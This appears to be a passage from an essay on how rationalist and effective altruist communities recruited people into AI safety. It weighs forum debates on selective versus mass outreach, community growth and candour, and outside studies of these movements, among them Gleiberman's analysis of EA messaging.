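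Both sides could accept that a few people do most of the valuable work and still disagree about where to look for them. Suppose targeted outreach reaches 100 people, 5% of whom can do excellent research, and a mass movement reaches 5,000 people, 0.1% of whom can. Each finds five researchers. The comparison with the bomb does not help estimate these percentages, because it begins after somebody has chosen the team.

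Choosing the team is harder than the rationalists made it sound. Open Philanthropy's standard process was a résumé screen, three work tests, an interview and the three-month trial. In most cases the hiring committee couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser suspected that several of the people it turned away could excel there in future. If an employer needs two months of someone's full-time work to judge them, a recruiter who tries to spot future AI researchers among students will often be wrong, which is a reason to begin with more students.

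But someone has to assess the extra people. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on a person he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Applications to the MATS fellowship rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. So the field seems to have more willing people than it can train. This is better evidence for the rationalists' view than anything they could have cited in 2019, although a larger pool also lets MATS be more selective.

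The rationalists and Leong may have been describing different years. In *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Acelas (2025) sketches a three-stage history and calls it naive. Before 2016, a few writers established why AI safety mattered, in works such as the Sequences and *Superintelligence*. From about 2016 to 2021, people gained skills and contacts through Open Philanthropy's AI programme, EA conferences and university groups, and the first training courses. When AI became news in 2022, this community could already turn public interest into careers. If this is roughly right, a few exceptional people mattered most when the field lacked arguments, and larger numbers of people became useful once there were jobs and courses for them.

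### Why rationalists built so little

Leong (2018) had already complained about the missing institutions in *Rationality as an EA Cause Area*, which proposed an organisation to develop the rationality community. He partly blamed effective altruism and AI safety for the absence of one, because people who might have started rationality groups had gone to work in those fields instead. He feared that the two fields were using up a community that had been a fantastic source of recruits for them.

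A member of the team that had rebuilt LessWrong answered that the team did not want a movement. The member compared the rationality community to academic physics or a successful start-up, which may need to grow but has some other purpose, and argued that a new field could have a research group in every university within twenty years and still be doing bad research. Habryka, from the same team, agreed that rationalists had neglected community-building, but thought they should first build the infrastructure that would let the community grow productively. He also doubted that the community's influence was small. He guessed that the Sequences had about ten times as many readers as MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, and that HPMOR had about a hundred times as many.

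A student group can tell interested readers what to do next, such as which professor to approach or which internship to apply for, and rationalists left most of that work to effective altruists. Another commenter thought LessWrong mainly attracted people who already reasoned well and then channelled them into effective altruism. If so, the shortage of rationality groups at universities is poor evidence that the rationality community had little influence there, because some members of the EA groups had probably come from LessWrong.

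### Growth and candour

The rationalists also believed that growth had made effective altruists less truthful. In their view, a movement that wants to grow has to protect its reputation, so it gives speaking slots to high-status people who are not especially rigorous and avoids low-status people with ideas worth hearing. Members notice this and become more guarded. The movement's money and standing also attract people who want those things more than they want to help, and who will push discussions towards conclusions that benefit them. The rationalists concluded that most effective altruists were not deeply committed to solving the problem and were trying to look as if they were solving it.

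Leong argued that effective altruism at least supplied a larger pool of possible recruits. A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Should rationality be a movement*, objected that a larger pool does not help if solving alignment requires an unusually disciplined way of thinking and popularity destroys that discipline. On this view, Leong needed to show that popularity was harmless.

An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said that both movements cared about reputation, sometimes too much and sometimes too little, and that a good reputation makes useful work easier. In the employee's view, less rigorous conference speakers had little influence on what the main organisations did. The employee also said that posts attacking those organisations were among the most popular on the EA Forum, and that the people who were afraid to speak were often well known, because they had something to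 lose. The employee asked for examples of low-status people whom effective altruists had ignored to their detriment.

Another commenter called this request a dodge, because nobody can decently publish a list of people they consider low-status or careless thinkers. Leong offered to send one name privately. Both had a point, but this leaves outsiders unable to check the accusation.

There is public evidence for a narrower claim, that an organisation can trade candour for reputation while it is still small. One reader pointed out that the Singularity Summit, MIRI's former conference, had courted high-status speakers much as EA conferences do. CFAR was tiny when it dropped AI from its official programme, although AI remained one of Salamon's main reasons for working there. In 2009, Yudkowsky advised keeping quiet in most company about which cause is best. The temptation seems to come from recruiting,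 which both movements did, though growth may make it worse.

The worry about money is more convincing. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* observed that when the largest funder favours AI, someone struggling to find a job in effective altruism may switch to AI out of necessity. This would happen in any well-funded field, though, and a person who mainly wants money can earn more at an AI company than at a charity.

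The LessWrong reader who remembered the Summit disagreed with two other people about commitment. This reader found effective altruists the most committed people they had ever met, and thought rationalists were more likely to want to improve their own lives. A different reader thought the argument separated the two groups in the wrong way, because people who learn to think clearly often start asking how to do good, and those who start with that question discover that they need to think clearly. This second reader had seen several communities outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and thought those where the two movements shared a core were healthier than those where they hardly overlapped.

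### The same objection to effective altruism

In 2013, donors asked why anyone should teach strangers to reason when effective altruism could find people who already wanted to help. Ten years later, people were asking a similar question about effective altruism, which was why anyone who cares about AI should pay for a general movement about doing good when students can come to AI safety through the news, a technical course or a machine learning department.

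*Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* suggested, very tentatively, that AI safety and effective altruism should grow apart. Until about 2022, AI safety had mostly been part of effective altruism. In future it could recruit from AI and machine learning, while effective altruism developed other causes and its general approach. AI safety would then be like global health, which effective altruists support but do not dominate. One commenter put effective altruists' spending on global health in 2021 at about $400 million, against nearly $70 billion of total development assistance for health, or about 0.6%.

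Commenters thought both sides might gain from separation. People who want to work on AI would not have to accept the idea of comparing all causes impartially, which one commenter said many AI safety people in effective altruism did not accept anyway. People who work on global health would have less reason to feel out of place. When one of them asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending, the organisers estimated that about 10% of attendees would be focused on global health. Another commenter compared effective altruism to a university, where graduates leave to do something else and new students keep arriving, so separation would be a sign of success.

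The web programme director of 80,000 Hours argued the opposite in a personal memo written after the organisation had made AI its focus. The director's main point was that nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI go well. Some of the most serious concerns, such as a small group using AI to seize power, had become prominent only recently. People in the field therefore have to judge for themselves what will help, and change course when they are wrong. They will also face new moral questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights, in a field full of hype, money and politics. The director thought effective altruism prepared people for this at least fairly well. Rationalists were also flexible and had produced new moral ideas, though in the director's view less so than effective altruists, and they were more concerned with accurate beliefs than with doing good. The professional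 AI safety community was less inclined to go back to first principles. A new movement designed for this might be better, but would be hard to build and slow to grow.

Salamon had defended CFAR's teaching in much the same way in 2016. The director's case adds morality to hers but has a similar weakness. One colleague who commented on the memo doubted that teaching the concepts achieved much, and thought that EA material mostly attracts people already inclined to think that way and connects them with one another. If so, effective altruism faces the same question as the workshops did about whether it changes people or mainly selects them, and a technical course that attracted the same people could replace much of it.

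A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that effective altruists in AI safety were still outperforming others person for person, for instance by founding useful research agendas. The grantmaker sees a lot of the field, but also helps decide who gets money to start new work. A fair comparison would match effective altruists with people of similar ability and funding who came from elsewhere, and nobody seems to have made one.

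According to another comment on the memo, the objection applies only to a particular period, perhaps just a few years, in which AI safety can do without effective altruism. Before AI risk was in the news, people had to be odd enough to take it seriously, and effective altruism helped them do that. Soon, people in the field may have to decide what kind of future they want AI to bring about, and a moral movement could help with that too.

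### Scholars who see one network

Researchers outside the movements have mostly not tried to separate the two routes. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, also announced a companion project on the working practices of people in AI alignment.

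Ahmed and co-authors open their paper with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI, decides to work on its risks after discussions about doing the most good, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. They say this approximates a real path, and the student could follow it through both movements without noticing. A LessWrong reader complained that the abstract and introduction were hard to read and never made the main point clear. But some insiders would agree with the argument. Under Leong's post, another LessWrong reader found it strange to draw sharp boundaries between the communities, because all the central EA organisations were full of people who read LessWrong or used to.

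Treating the communities as one makes sense for a study of how ideas gain authority, because the same forums and funders may support an idea whichever community it came from. It is less useful to a donor choosing between a workshop and a student group. A study of four sites within the community also can't show how many people enter AI safety from outside it.

Transformer describes the same network in terms of money and friendship. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and funders and researchers in the Bay Area often share offices and houses and have personal relationships with each other. Transformer grants that this is efficient for a small field trying to move quickly, but warns that people in such a network can mistake groupthink for truth. The network also makes it less important which movement a newcomer meets first, because within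 a year they may know people from both.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) treat rationalism and effective altruism as two of seven related ideologies, along with transhumanism and longtermism, and trace the group back to twentieth-century eugenics. Intellectual history of this kind can show that the movements have shared origins, but people with the same intellectual origins may want opposite things. Those who read about superintelligence in the same places now include people racing to build it and people who want to stop them. Shared origins also cannot explain why a particular student chose safety research.

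The most detailed outside study, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023), argues that the movement has presented different aims to different audiences from the beginning. It offered the public and new recruits evidence-based giving to the global poor. Among committed members, it promoted the agenda of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists (people who want to use technology to transcend human limits), which centred on AI and existential risk. In her account, vague phrases such as "doing good" let both projects share a name, and the more respectable one drew people into the other. If she is right, students who came to AI safety through EA did so more because the movement's leaders had planned that route than because they happened to reason their way there.

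Gleiberman observed the movement online for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, including 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia, an older forum. She also used web archives to recover deleted pages and traced funding between organisations. She did not interview members, because she expected their answers to be less candid than what they wrote to one another. Her concern was reasonable, since CEA advises members to consult it before they speak to journalists. But without interviews, no member could tell her if she had misread a joke or a private disagreement. She also gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, so her evidence covers their views better than it covers what ordinary recruits heard.

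Gleiberman shows convincingly that AI risk was part of effective altruism from early on. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animals and then often found the arguments about existential risk convincing. The dispute is over whether leaders concealed this. Gleiberman quotes several of them, including MacAskill and Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, complaining that the public wrongly took effective altruism to be only about giving to the poor. She thinks the movement's own messages caused the confusion, while the leaders describe it as a misunderstanding they want to correct. Muehlhauser's 2013 overview openly listed the far future among the movement's main causes, and 80,000 Hours has put AI at or near the top of its public list of problems since 2016. Anyone who looked could find this material, though a student who had only seen a talk about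 malaria nets might still have been surprised by it.

In the surveys, most effective altruists who prioritized the long-term future had started with another cause. Either a funnel or honest persuasion would produce this pattern. To distinguish between the two, someone would have to ask people who joined effective altruism because of global poverty and now work on AI when they first heard about AI risk, who told them, and whether they felt misled.
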